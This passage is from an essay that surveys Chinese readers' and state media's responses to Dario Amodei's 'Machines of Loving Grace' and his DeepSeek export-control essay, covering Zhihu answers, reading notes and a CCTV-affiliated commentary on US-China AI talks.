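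The fan gave reasons for the same suspicion. This was Amodei's first essay since he started using his Twitter account, where he had turned off comments, and he published it on a website under his own name, as Altman does. The fan believed that both companies needed to raise a second large round of money, and that optimism would help them raise it, delay the bursting of an AI bubble and separate Amodei from the "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster.

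Amodei more or less admits to the last of these motives. He begins the essay by complaining that people take him for a doomer because he talks so much about risk. He says he had avoided writing about AI's benefits because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. Fundraising could also have been a motive, but the only evidence for it in the answers is the timing.

One answer treats the essay as scripture. Its writer thought Amodei had noticed that many people bought into Altman's "god-making" (造神), though many others cursed it, and had now written his own first "gospel" to win believers. In this account, AGI is the god and the head of the company is its prophet, who has to predict the future, make promises to believers and frighten unbelievers. The writer saw "Grace" in the title as an obvious religious hint and traced it to Brautigan's poem, adding that critics disagree on whether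 the poem is sincere or ironic and that people are just as torn about AGI. The answer ends by saying that nobody would recognize Amodei and that he should work on his image, starting by losing 15 kilograms.

Amodei anticipates this criticism near the start of the essay, where he objects to AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. The Zhihu reader doesn't mention this passage. It isn't a complete defense, because a writer can reject prophecy and still promise an end to most disease. But the essay fits the scheme badly in one respect, because its threats are aimed at hostile governments, not at people who merely doubt that powerful AI is coming.

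Between jokes, the same reader argues that AI trained on huge amounts of data will have strengths and weaknesses unlike a person's. The reader thinks that how soon it matters will depend on how quickly people adopt it and whether it can act in the physical world, as with self-driving cars. Amodei would accept much of this, since he also expects the physical world and human habits to slow AI down.

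### Democracy, China and rule by AI

Three of the answers show that Amodei's politics did reach Chinese readers. The reader with the scores summarized the whole essay, including the entente strategy, translated as 协约战略, a term that recalls the First World War. In the summary, democracies control powerful AI and use it to promote freedom and human rights around the world. The summary omits isolating adversaries, blocking their access to chips, and achieving military superiority, so the strategy sounds much gentler than in English.

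Another reader objected to "Why the U.S. should fight Cold War 2", an article that Amodei links to in his section on governance. The reader thought it was against China throughout and typical of how the West had always treated the country. One article can't support a claim about the whole West, but Amodei chose to link to it, and he writes in the same section that the world seems headed for a second Cold War. The reader's answer pointed to some highlighted sentences, which the copy doesn't preserve, so the reader may have been objecting to more of the essay than the link.

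The fan's political objection was about rule by AI, not about China. Amodei thinks highly of democracy, and the fan understood him to expect AI with excellent moral judgment as well as great intelligence. The fan asked whether reaching a higher form of civilization would then mean a dictatorship by AI, in which people could no longer choose how to live. Amodei's strategy is mostly about which governments control AI, so it doesn't settle this question. He partly answers it in the section on poverty, where he opposes handing economic policy to AI even if it could do the job. By the fan's own account, Amodei also wants AI to assist judges, which is far from having it govern people.

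### Two readers' notes

Jianjing Lin, who uses AI for research every day, read the essay in early 2026 and concluded in *Reading Notes* that powerful AI had already arrived. Lin pointed to the sudden popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the first week of the year, and to a month of falling share prices for software companies. Lin also cited an assistant called David, writing, "He's better than me now." David ran on a small computer at Lin's home, had read all of Lin's projects, followed new papers and suggested research ideas.

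Lin's summary of powerful AI includes long tasks, millions of copies and speed, but leaves out the hardest requirement in Amodei's definition, intelligence beyond a Nobel Prize winner's. Without that requirement, it is much easier to say that powerful AI is already here.

In *Reading Notes of Dario Amodei's Blog*, which is undated and written in English, a doctoral student in an AI-related field describes finding Amodei's essays through a Chinese summary of "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". The summary led the student to the English original, and then to "The Urgency of Interpretability" and "Machines of Loving Grace".

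The student most liked Amodei's question about where extra intelligence helps and where something else is holding people back. The section on democracy and authoritarianism seemed "rather personal" to the student, a product of Amodei's background, and a footnote there quotes his sentence about free trade failing to make China more liberal. Under the heading "AI and Politics", the student wrote only that the topic was too large and would have to wait. The notes contain no opinion on whether America should keep its chips from China, although the export-control essay was the first the student read.

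The student said more about interpretability. To them it seemed to be on the right track, but they said looking for faults in a huge neural network would be "like eliminating cancer cells of a blue whale".

### Anger over the export-control essay

The angriest response to the DeepSeek essay exists in two unsigned English versions. One is *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, from GenAI Assembling, a community of AI developers, researchers and investors that holds events in the San Francisco Bay Area. The other, Coinlive's *why anthropic ceo is hostile to deepseek and chinese ai*, is longer and reads like a translation from Chinese. It credits Anthropic with "never releasing futures", where "futures" looks like a literal translation of 期货, Chinese tech slang for products announced before they exist.

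The writer found it hypocritical that Amodei hoped to cure disease and end poverty in the first essay, then wanted to keep American chips from China in the second, a few months later. The writer also reported that many Chinese AI practitioners had publicly lost their "basic respect" for Amodei and Anthropic overnight. Neither version names or quotes any of these practitioners, so this is better evidence of one writer's anger than of a general mood.

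The two essays also differ less than they seem to. "Machines of Loving Grace" had already proposed blocking adversaries' access to chips as part of the entente strategy. A reader who knew only its hopeful sections, or a summary as gentle as the one on Zhihu, could easily have thought Amodei had changed his mind by the second essay.

The writer also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by repeating an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which the writer took to be smuggled, while insisting that export controls were working. But controls can work despite some smuggling, because they may still keep a country from getting the millions of chips that Amodei thought the most powerful AI would need. The writer also claimed that Amodei used the report to show that DeepSeek could not have trained its V3 model for $6 million. In fact, Amodei used it to estimate the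 company's total spending, which he distinguished from the cost of training one model.

Both versions attribute Amodei's hostility to commercial rivalry. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 had just shown that such models could be good and cheap. Only Coinlive's version adds a second motive, government contracts. It describes Anthropic as shut out of Stargate, a large AI project backed by the White House, and Amodei as using a hard line on China to join the circle that makes American AI policy. This might explain why he wrote when he did, but he held the view before R1 came out.

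A year later, Chinese commentators were still arguing over his motives. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on the output of someone else's. That same week the US government blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on military use. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that 36Kr saw the accusations as lobbying, timed to help Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

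心智观察所 (Xinzhi Observatory), a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, was more generous. It argued that Amodei considers highly capable AI dangerous in anyone's hands, and that he draws red lines for the Pentagon as well as for Chinese companies. That reading fits Anthropic's actions that week better than it fits "Machines of Loving Grace", where Amodei cares a great deal that democracies get powerful AI first.

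### The essay in a state broadcaster's account

By mid-2026, Chinese institutions were treating Anthropic's publications as American policy proposals. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) challenged a paper in which Anthropic says it prefers a future where the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months. To get there, the company wants tighter chip controls, less Chinese access to American models and more promotion of American AI abroad. Two weeks later, a Fudan University research center published *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), which discusses an essay Amodei had published four days earlier.

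On 30 August, the WeChat account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) returned to the older essay in "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" (2026). The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and officials often use it to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's article begins with Amodei's promises of a cure for most diseases, a doubled lifespan, an end to poverty, and people moved to tears at the sight.

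Amodei's conclusion also lists a revival of liberal democracy and human rights among the things that might move people to tears. The Chinese article has an ellipsis at that point, between poverty and the tears. An ellipsis in Chinese often just means "and so on", so it doesn't prove that an editor removed the phrase on purpose. Either way, the article included the hopes its readers could share with Amodei but left out the one directed against governments like their own.

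Yuyuan Tantian then reported that 47% of American developers used Claude Code and that Anthropic was preparing for a record share sale. Yet many Americans feared what AI would do to them, and China's industry ministry had warned that Claude Code could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. The account asked how a company so sure it was saving humanity had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony.

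The account's response turned to the AI talks that Chinese and American officials were due to hold before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September. In the passages that Bloomberg quotes, it accused Washington of failing to police its own companies while trying to turn American "safety boundaries" into rules for the whole world. Before any substantive talks, it wanted the United States to prove that its AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted the two sides to decide together what counted as a real security threat and what was only competition. Amodei had hoped that his adversaries would one day accept an order led by democracies, but the account rejected an order "partly defined by American companies".
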